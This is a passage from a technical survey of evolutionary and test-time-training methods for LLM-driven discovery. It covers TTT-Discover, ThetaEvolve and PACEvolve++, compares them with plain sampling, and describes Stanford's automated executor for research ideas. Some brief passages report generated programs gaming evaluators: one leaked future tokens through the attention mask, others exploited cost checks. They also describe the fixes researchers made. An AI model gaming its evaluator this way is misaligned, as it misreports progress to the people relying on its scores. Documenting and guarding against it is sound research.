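| New best | 1.1 | 3.15 | 2.15 | 0.72 |

GRPO encourages the two ordinary attempts, while the entropic objective discourages them. Under the entropic objective, a failed attempt also scores only 0.43 below an ordinary one, compared with 2.22 under GRPO, so the model loses little by trying something that may not work.

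The software actually compares each rollout with the mean of the others in its group, which makes a lone success stand out even more. In this group of four, the new best would get an advantage of about 10.

### Choosing beta, and the KL penalty

Earlier work on this objective recommended β = 2. In the example, that would give advantages of −0.84, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.46, so the model would still learn to repeat ordinary results. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to pick one value that worked across tasks. A large β can make training unstable early on, when a few lucky attempts score far above the rest. With a small β, the advantages nearly vanish later, when the scores are close together.

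TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of rollouts. It raises β until the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the rollouts' shares of the total weight and equal shares reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and splitting all the weight equally among half of the rollouts would give exactly this value. In the example, β is about 19.2. If the gaps between the four rewards were ten times smaller, β would be ten times larger and the advantages would stay the same. The model thus gets as strong a signal from tiny improvements near the record as from big ones at the start. The drawback is that when scores differ only by chance, the rule amplifies those differences in the same way.

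Training also includes a KL penalty, separate from the rule for β, to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty lowers a rollout's advantage if the trained model is more likely than the original model to produce that rollout, and raises the advantage if it is less likely. The penalty is left out of the example.

### Which earlier solution to build on

To keep near-copies of the best solution from taking over the search, TTT-Discover ranks the solutions in its pool with a version of PUCT, a rule that AlphaZero uses to decide which moves to explore:

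score = Q + c × (range of rewards in the pool) × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best reward that any attempt starting from this solution has achieved, or the solution's own reward if the search has not yet built on it. AlphaZero uses the average outcome instead, but for discovery one excellent descendant is enough. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. P is higher for solutions that rank better in the pool, and c is a constant set to 1. T is the total number of times the search has built on any solution, and n is the number of times it has built on this one or its descendants. A solution's bonus roughly halves after its first use, keeps shrinking with further use, and slowly grows while the solution goes unused.

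The search picks several starting solutions at once, but never a solution together with its own ancestor or descendant. After each round, it adds the two best new solutions from each starting solution to the pool. It then trims the pool to the 1,000 best solutions, but always keeps the ones the search began with.

### Set-up and cost

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Each run had 50 training steps. In each step, the system picked eight starting solutions, generated 64 rollouts from each (512 in total), and updated the model once. The updates used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The researchers used almost the same settings for every problem.

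A rollout consists of the model's reasoning followed by code. In the mathematical problems, the system runs the code to obtain a construction and scores the construction. In the other problems, the code itself is the solution. An invalid solution receives a reward of 0. A full run of 25,600 rollouts costs about $500 in model use, or about 2 cents per rollout, on Tinker, an online training service. This excludes the cost of the machines that test the candidates.

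### Results

| Task | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 (AI) | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50313 (AI) | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 (AI) | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 (human) | 1,161 |
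| MLA kernel on an MI300X, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,654 (human) | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 (human) | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher is better) | 848,373,282 (AI) | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell denoising, blood cells (higher is better) | 0.64 (human) | 0.71 |

Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. We split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, and for each integer k, we count the pairs in which the number from A is exactly k larger than the number from B. The aim is to choose the sets so that the largest of these counts is as small as possible. This minimum, divided by n, approaches a constant as n grows, and the problem is to find that constant. A step function describing how densely A fills each part of the range is enough to prove an upper bound on the constant.

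TTT-Discover found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95. The new bound improved on AlphaEvolve's by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record, partly because AlphaEvolve's improvement was tiny. Sampling 25,600 answers from the model without training it on the problem also beat AlphaEvolve. The best lower bound at the time was 0.379005, so TTT-Discover closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds.

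On the first autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover started from random functions and ended with a function that had 30,000 steps. Its programs first used gradient-based optimization, then mostly linear programming, which optimizes a quantity subject to linear constraints. The decisive later idea was to work only where the convolution was close to its peak. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave no advice during the run, unlike the mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve. Davide Torlo, a mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome, reviewed both new bounds and noted that they are easy to verify, because this only requires evaluating each function at a finite set of points.

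TTT-Discover did not reach AlphaEvolve's 0.9610 on the second autocorrelation inequality. It matched the best known results for packing 26 and 32 circles into a square.

The kernel tasks came from competitions run by GPU Mode, a community of GPU programmers. TriMul is an operation in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. The trained model's kernels beat the best human entries on all four types of chip, although the reward came only from timings on the H100. On the older A100, the running time fell from 4,531 to 2,198 microseconds. The kernels merge many small operations to avoid moving data in and out of memory, and leave the large matrix multiplications to an existing library.

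The competition's organizers wrote that this strategy resembles the best human solutions but is better executed. They also warned that the kernel stores intermediate values in 16-bit precision, which the competition's tolerances allow but which could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The evaluator checked accuracy only on its own test cases, so such problems elsewhere would not have affected the score.

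MLA is an attention operation in DeepSeek's language models, and its competition ran on AMD's MI300X chip. The researchers couldn't rent enough of these chips, so they trained on timings from NVIDIA's H200 and hoped the kernels would transfer. On all three MI300X machines they tested, the best kernel was slightly slower on average than the top human entry. The table shows results from the first machine. The kernels relied mainly on PyTorch's automatic compiler and added little optimization of their own.

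TTT-Discover's programs would have come first in two past AtCoder contests, in which hundreds of people write programs for hard optimization problems. In contest 39, which involves drawing a fishing net around as many of the right fish as possible, it would have won by 65 points out of 567,000. That run started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth. In contest 58, a production-planning task, the run started from scratch and narrowly beat the AI agent that won the actual contest.

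In the biology task, a denoising program estimates the true gene activity in single cells from measurements that miss many of the molecules present. The benchmark splits the observed molecules into two sets and checks how well the denoised first set predicts the second. TTT-Discover started from MAGIC, a widely used method, and trained on pancreas data. The resulting program scored 0.71 on blood cells and 0.73 on lung cells, while MAGIC scored 0.64 on both. Evolutionary search with a frozen gpt-oss-120b scored 0.70 and 0.71.

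So far, this result provides little information about biology. The new program includes steps that directly optimize the benchmark's metric. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed it, found the change simple and consistent with how MAGIC works, but cautioned that better metrics may not lead to new biological insights. He recommended testing it on biologically relevant tasks.

### Ablations

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested variants of their system on the TriMul kernel, giving each the same number of rollouts. They used their own timing set-up, so the full system's figure differs slightly from the official one.

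| Training | Starting solution | Best time (microseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best so far | 1,329 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always the initial one | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always the initial one | 5,329 |
| None | Always the initial one | 5,352 |

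Training barely helped when every attempt began from the initial program. With PUCT, training on the average reward cut the time by only 4%, compared with 42% for the adaptive entropic objective. Only the top two variants beat the best human time of 1,371. A much simpler reuse rule did nearly as well as PUCT, so reusing earlier attempts matters more than PUCT itself. The ablations cover just one task, with a single best time for each variant, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker variants.

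### EvoTune and ThetaEvolve

EvoTune, introduced in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025), combined evolutionary search with training before TTT-Discover did. It alternates between searching with a FunSearch-style pool of programs and fine-tuning the model on the programs' scores. In tests with small models (1 to 3.8 billion parameters), EvoTune found better algorithms for combinatorial problems than search alone did with the same number of outputs, up to 22,400. The training required extra computation, however. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe EvoTune's training method as largely standard, with no special emphasis on the single best result.

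*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with GRPO inside an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's loop. Each step takes 32 programs from a pool and generates 16 new versions of each. The pool holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in the original open-source version, because a small pool stopped helping in long runs.

Near the record, most changes make a program worse, so under GRPO the safest way to earn a high reward is to copy a good program. ThetaEvolve therefore gives a negative reward to any program that duplicates one in the pool. The entropic objective partly discourages copying even without this penalty, because it treats a copy of the record as ordinary once another rollout in the group beats it.

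With an 8-billion-parameter model, ThetaEvolve lowered the bound in the first autocorrelation inequality from AlphaEvolve's 1.503164 to 1.503133 by making small adjustments to AlphaEvolve's solution. When it started from scratch, it reached only 1.5068. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover from scratch on a similar but reportedly weaker model, with fewer rollouts, and it reached 1.50525. On the second inequality, the two systems were nearly equal, at 0.9472 for TTT-Discover and 0.9468 for ThetaEvolve.

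Wang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing, froze it and used it to search on other problems. It improved programs faster than the untrained model, so it had apparently learned something general about improving them. Rewarding the model only for correctly formatted edits gave worse results than no training, so the gains did not come just from learning the format. Training that always restarted from the initial program also did worse than searching with an untrained model and a pool, which agrees with TTT-Discover's ablations on the importance of reuse.

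### Training only an adviser

In EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, one model both decides what to try and writes the code, so a good idea can earn a low reward because of a bug. The best models are also costly to train, and their weights may not be available. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. An adviser with 4 or 8 billion parameters proposes ideas, judges whether they are new and selects which to test. A frozen Gemini 3.1 Pro turns the selected ideas into code, and the reward trains only the adviser.

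PACEvolve++ is meant for problems where each test takes minutes or hours, which makes 512 rollouts per step impractical. Yan and colleagues argue that existing objectives become unstable in small groups once the scores are close together. GRPO then turns small score differences into large updates, and the entropic objective puts too much weight on outliers.

Their objective changes gradually during the search. At first, the advantage is mainly the reward minus the group's mean, which helps the adviser learn which directions are promising. Later, it depends increasingly on how much a rollout adds to the best result. This is measured by taking every set of, say, three rollouts that includes the given one and checking how far the set's best score would drop without it. In the four-attempt example, the new best adds 0.1 to each of its sets, while the ordinary attempts add nothing because each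 of their sets contains another rollout at least as good.

Yan and colleagues compared this with the objectives of ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover by training the same advisers with each. The three tasks were assigning parts of a large language model to different processors, recommending videos, and predicting how combinations of mutations affect a protein. PACEvolve++ reached the best final reward on all three. On the first task, the same search without training reached a similar, nearly optimal solution but needed twice as many candidates. The entropic objective was the least stable of those tested. These results come from small groups and slow evaluators, so they don't contradict TTT-Discover's results with groups of 64.

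*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept TTT-Discover's entropic objective and PUCT but trained only an adviser, while a frozen model, GLM-5.2, wrote the code. On a task of packing irregular shapes, training an 8-billion-parameter adviser raised the score from 84.85 to 91.89 out of 100. The same small model scored 41.63 when trained to write whole solutions by itself.

They also tried gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model to compare the adviser approach's cost with TTT-Discover's. The adviser approach scored 83.19 for about $120, and TTT-Discover scored 83.72 for about $283. Part of the saving comes from using far fewer rollouts (3,840 instead of 25,600), so the comparison doesn't show how much the division of labour saves on its own.

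### Where the records stand

Other systems have since beaten most of these results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. By May 2026 its agents had lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380871. *EurekAgent* reached 0.380870 the following month without training a model. In October, Liu, Chen and colleagues reached 0.380862 with a frozen gpt-oss-120b that kept notes on what had worked (*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, 2026).

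| Task | TTT-Discover | Later best | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380862 | Liu and colleagues |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50287 | 1.502745 | Liu and colleagues |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9591 | 0.9626 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,262 | 1,128 | Public leaderboard entry, timed by Jiang and colleagues |
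| AtCoder contest 58 (higher is better) | 848,414,228 | 850,082,731 | Jiang and colleagues |

The TriMul row lists 1,262 microseconds for TTT-Discover's kernel, not the official 1,161, because Jiang and colleagues re-timed all the kernels with the same software. Their own kernel took 1,129 microseconds.

The mathematical records above are all constructions, and each bounds an unknown constant from only one side. A bound from the other side has to hold for every possible function, so it requires a proof. In *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, Kim and Pilanci (2026) used one AI agent to propose mathematical constraints and another to check them and look for counterexamples, followed by human review. This raised the lower bound on the Erdős constant from 0.379005 to 0.37912, narrowing the gap by 0.000115, more than the 0.000065 by which all the AI constructions together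 have lowered the human record. Kim and Pilanci also raised the lower bound for the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.28 to 1.2937, still far below the upper bound of 1.502745.

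## Evolution and training compared with plain repeated sampling

The search method, the language model, the amount of computing and the way people framed the problem all contribute to a new record, so we can't tell from the record alone how much each one mattered. The simplest way to test the search method is to compare it with asking the same model for many independent answers and keeping the best one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this baseline alongside TTT-Discover. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the best of 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b gave a bound of 0.380906, already lower than AlphaEvolve's published 0.380924.

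AlphaEvolve used the older Gemini 2.0 models, so the newer model may explain the difference. The other methods in the table below all used gpt-oss-120b to write 25,600 candidate programs, so the model doesn't explain differences between them. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The two rows from Liu and colleagues show results for a frozen model with TTT-Discover's rule for reusing earlier solutions (PUCT).

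| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve (Gemini 2.0) | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Independent samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| PUCT, frozen model (Liu and colleagues) | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.9537 |
| PUCT with training (TTT-Discover) | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
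| PUCT with written notes (Liu and colleagues) | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.9608 |

On the Erdős problem, independent sampling beat both OpenEvolve and PUCT with a frozen model. On the two autocorrelation inequalities it came last, and on the first it did not reach the human record of 1.50973. How much a search method helps therefore depends heavily on the problem. These figures come from two research groups and appear to be single runs, so the small gaps could be due to chance.

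### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test gives every method the same model, instructions, starting program, evaluator and budget, and repeats each run several times. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

An evolutionary system's results can depend heavily on its prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system designed to need few samples, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Its default prompt includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. All three runs with that prompt reached the system's published result, compared with only one of three runs with a minimal prompt. A rival system with a plainer prompt could therefore look less efficient even if its search were just as good.

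Researchers usually define an equal budget as an equal number of candidate programs, but some candidates use far more tokens than others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. An evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolved candidates use more because their prompts contain the program to be edited and parts of the archive, both of which grow during a run. With equal numbers of candidates, independent sampling therefore got only about a sixth as much computing as evolution.

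Repeated runs matter because results vary by chance. An earlier paper by the same group, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compared the three systems over 40 runs per task. On one task, planning data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX was the worst of the three after a single run but the best when the top result of 40 runs was kept. The group's later token study found that the evaluator had accepted understated costs from the best EvoX program on this task, which may explain part of the reversal. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Its evaluator had no such flaw, but a smaller reversal still occurred, with AdaEvolve leading after one run and EvoX after 40.

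### Sampling against a full evolutionary system

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple baselines, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random sample of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour higher-scoring programs, so it lacks the selection step that defines evolutionary search.

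The comparison of both baselines with ShinkaEvolve covered nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method used a minimal prompt and Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem. All three methods tied on two problems. The table shows results for the other seven and includes AlphaEvolve's for reference, although AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and it had more expert help.

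| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
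| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. The baselines finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because their samples can run in parallel. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the results are stronger evidence that the methods perform similarly than that one is better.

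Reformulating one problem had a much larger effect than the choice of method. On an uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

The baselines were also competitive outside mathematics. With 50 programs per problem, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. The researchers also used the systems to design "scaffolds", fixed sequences of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling did equally well, but both did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer.

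Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Sequential sampling won in six, so access to earlier working programs seems to have helped.

### Editing only the best program

A method between independent sampling and full evolution, and simpler than the latter, is to always edit the best program found so far. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a frozen model write 64 or 512 edits of the current best program per round. An edit that did at least as well as that program became the new starting point. Their method keeps no archive and does not try to preserve variety.

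Beck and colleagues tested it on three mathematical tasks, with a different open model for each and three runs per method. On circle packing, it slightly beat ThetaEvolve's published result, by less than one hundred-millionth. On the Erdős problem, a 24-billion-parameter model reached 0.380898, better than AlphaEvolve but worse than TTT-Discover, which used a much larger model. That run used about 36,000 samples, more than TTT-Discover's 25,600. They also tried keeping several programs, favouring unusual ones, dividing the pool into groups and showing the model the output of its code. None of these significantly improved the results on the Erdős problem, and most made them worse.

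On the problem of sums and differences of sets, every method reached the same top score of 1.1095, well below AlphaEvolve's 1.1584. The starting program searched only integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run, the researchers switched to a different model, removed the starting program and told the model what good sets look like, and the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they changed several things at once, the hint may not explain the whole gain, but the original starting code had clearly led every method to search for the wrong kind of set.

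In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested such additions on a much larger scale. A harness is the software that controls which earlier programs the model sees and how many new ones it writes. They started with the simple method of editing the best program and added the components of OpenEvolve's and TTT-Discover's harnesses one at a time. They tested TTT-Discover's search without its training. They evaluated 30 harnesses with four models on three mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million rollouts.

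The researchers ran each harness five times on each of the 12 combinations of model and problem, then estimated how often its best results would beat those of the simple method on at least seven combinations. The top harness usually edited the best program but picked a random earlier one 20% of the time. It won 91% of these comparisons, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of harnesses tested. The full OpenEvolve design won only 3%. A lack of computing is unlikely to explain its poor result, because the budgets were equal only in rollouts and it probably used more tokens than the simple method.

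Starting 12 runs with various harnesses and stopping the weakest at several checkpoints raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75% for the same number of rollouts. All of these runs were short, with 160 rollouts each for gpt-oss-120b, so some harnesses might do better in runs as long as TTT-Discover's.

### What the search spends its budget on

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on 16 mathematical and programming-contest tasks, with five language models and 100 iterations per run. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most iterations went to branches that did not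 lead to it.

The most common kind of edit was tuning numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were rarer but more likely to raise the score. To see how much of the progress came from tuning, the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted their settings with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing which values to test next. After 24 evaluations each, the tuned programs matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of 15 cases. Ordinary tuning could therefore replace much of the later search, although evolution had already produced the programs they tuned.

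Pelleriti and colleagues also reran each of the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs ten times. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. This is weak evidence about whether the breakthroughs were repeatable, because the earlier program in the prompt may already have scored that much.

### Keeping notes instead of training

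Liu and colleagues asked whether a system can learn from its attempts without changing the model's weights. They replaced the training in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with written notes and kept the rest of the search. Every two steps, the frozen model reviews recent results and writes short guidelines, for example on avoiding a coding error. It also describes the ideas behind successful edits, and later prompts include these descriptions so that the model can apply the ideas to other programs.

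On all five mathematical tasks, notes gave better results than training. On three tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, they also needed 83–85% less computation and about half the time, counting the extra model calls for writing and using the notes. However, the training results came from the original papers, not from repeated runs.

Some of their other results suggest that luck played a part. On the first autocorrelation inequality, keeping only the guidelines or only the ideas gave bounds of about 1.506, no real improvement over keeping no notes, while keeping both gave 1.5027. The two kinds of notes may work well together, or that run may have been lucky. On the second inequality, combining notes with training gave a worse result than using neither. Still, the experiments make it plausible that much of TTT-Discover's gain on these problems comes from remembering what worked, which doesn't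 require changing the model's weights.

Beck and colleagues trained a model on circle packing using evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a model's weights and then shifts the weights in the directions that scored well. Training raised the average score but lowered the best one. Making the random changes without the learning step gave better top results, and ordinary sampling was better still. The finding supports Yuksekgonul and colleagues' argument that a good average is the wrong goal for discovery, but it doesn't test TTT-Discover, which trains differently.

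### The case for evolution and training

On some tasks, independent sampling falls far behind more elaborate methods. In these comparisons, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave independent sampling and TTT-Discover the same model and 25,600 attempts each.

| Task | Independent samples | TTT-Discover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA kernel on an MI300X, microseconds (lower is better) | 2,286 | 1,669 |
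| AtCoder contest 39 (higher is better) | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher is better) | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell denoising, blood cells (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On the TriMul task, the best kernel from repeated sampling was slower than the fifth-best human entry. A fast kernel combines many separate optimizations, and a single answer rarely contains them all. In the ablations, reusing earlier solutions accounted for most of the reduction in runtime, but beating the best human entry also required training. None of the studies of simpler methods described above included a GPU kernel, so it is unclear whether notes or repeated edits of the best program would work as well on this task.

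Slow evaluation is another reason to search carefully. If each test takes hours, a method can't make up for poor candidates by generating six times as many, so it is fairer to compare methods using equal numbers of tests than equal tokens. On Oved and colleagues' five tasks, however, the choice makes little difference. Evolution's average advantage over independent sampling is 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal tokens.

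*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives better evidence for evolution on small budgets. The task was to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 candidates, with the same model and evaluator. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts.

Some comparisons also put evolution at a disadvantage. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its answers hit the model's length limit before finishing, so its loss to independent sampling on the Erdős problem is weak evidence against evolution. Oved and colleagues found that evolution was still improving at the largest token budget they could compare, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks. A larger budget would probably have favoured evolution more.

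### Which tasks reward search

Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal token budgets, after removing programs that cheated the evaluators. Evolution's advantage was at most 5% in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. On a task of scheduling requests to language models, all three systems were within 1% of sampling. Sampling is a sensible first choice for practical work of this kind.

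A small gap in score can still matter when the aim is a record. On circle packing, a 4% deficit means a score of about 2.53 instead of 2.636, while the leading systems differ only in the fourth decimal place or beyond. Independent sampling came much closer in Gideoni and colleagues' test, reaching 2.632, perhaps because they used a stronger model.

The three large margins, of 23% to 28%, were all on the Heilbronn problem, where a good arrangement can be improved many times. In other studies, building on earlier solutions also helped on this problem. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling by 9% in Gideoni and colleagues' test, and Gupta and colleagues saw some of their clearest gains on this problem from occasionally returning to older programs. But part of the improvement may come from simple tuning. In one run studied by Pelleriti and colleagues, evolution reached 0.521 on a version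 of the problem, while tuning a single program from the middle of the run gave 0.886.

Beating AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem takes little search, while on the autocorrelation inequalities, reusing earlier solutions improves the bounds and training or notes improve them further. In contest programming, how well sampling does seems to depend on the budget. It did well with 50 programs per problem, but with 25,600 it finished 9% behind TTT-Discover on AtCoder contest 58. In the denoising task, OpenEvolve nearly matched TTT-Discover without training, so reuse accounts for nearly all of the gain over sampling. The best evidence for training comes from GPU kernels, though mainly from one kernel.

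In some areas, the right baseline is a search method without a language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum information from errors. A conventional genetic algorithm found codes that store more information, with a total of 1,037 across all code sizes, compared with 704 for the language-model search. It also used 14,000 evaluations instead of 213,000. But the language model's best codes scored 12.0 on a measure that also counts protection against errors, while the genetic algorithm's codes scored at most 4.0 on the two sizes the researchers checked. The genetic algorithm received no feedback on error protection, so this comparison doesn't settle which method is better.

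## The Stanford execution experiments: training a model to propose better research ideas

In the mathematics and programming tasks described so far, a computer can score a candidate directly. A research idea written in prose is harder to score because someone first has to turn it into an experiment. A group at Stanford University measured how much that step changes people's opinion of an idea, then automated the step so that a model could learn from the results.

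### Judged ideas and executed ideas

In an earlier study from the same group, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* whether this advantage survived once people carried out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors.

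The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the reviewers' average scores, out of 10, with those given to the written ideas in the earlier study.

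| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, this difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's ideas had looked better than they were, but weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

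Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed small gains, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Six of the model's ideas had also called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money, but leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions. Careless execution doesn't seem to explain the drop either. People working on the model's ideas spent less time (94 hours, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the quality of the code and its faithfulness to the idea about equally in both groups.

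Scores given before execution mostly correlated weakly with scores given afterwards. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Scores given before execution would therefore be a poor reward for training a model. Si and colleagues suggested using the outcomes of experiments instead, but scoring 43 ideas in their own study had taken more than 4,000 hours of skilled work.

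### The automated executor

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) presented software that does this work automatically. The software takes a batch of ideas written in prose, implements them, and measures how well each one works. The result serves as a reward, called an execution reward. The model that proposes the ideas is called the ideator.

The software has three parts:

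- The implementer turns an idea into code. It sends a language model the idea and the baseline program and asks for ten versions of the necessary edits in parallel. If an edit doesn't fit the original files, the model sees the error log and can revise it up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits.
- The scheduler regularly checks for new programs, works out what hardware each one needs and submits it when that hardware is free.
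- The worker runs the program on graphics processors and uploads the measurements. If the program crashes, the worker stops and the idea gets no valid result.

None of these steps checks whether the code does what the idea describes, so a low score can mean a bad idea or a bad implementation.

Si and colleagues set up two tasks. The first is based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The researchers instead gave every run 25 minutes of training and used 1/loss as the reward. They measured the time needed to reach 3.28 only for the best solution.

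The second task is to improve GRPO. The baseline program uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition math problems, within a fixed time. The reward is the highest accuracy the model reaches on validation problems during training. In both tasks the ideator could propose anything from new settings to a new algorithm.

### The future-token leak

A GPT model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Programs usually process a whole passage at once to save time, so the attention step uses a mask to hide later tokens from earlier positions. Several times during early development of the nanoGPT task, some of the generated programs changed the attention step in a way that leaked information about later tokens. The network then had access to part of the answer, so its loss could fall without its predictions improving.

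The leak could have ruined the search even if it began as an ordinary bug, because a leaking program would score better than those without the leak, and the search would build on it.

Si and colleagues closed the leak by fixing all the evaluation settings and writing a separate routine that predicts one token at a time. Later tokens are not yet in the input, so a faulty mask cannot reveal them. Every training run ends with this test, so ideas that change the network's structure have to work in both the normal training code and the token-by-token code. For the GRPO task, the researchers put the validation code in a separate file that the executor could not read or change.

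### Evolutionary search with frozen models

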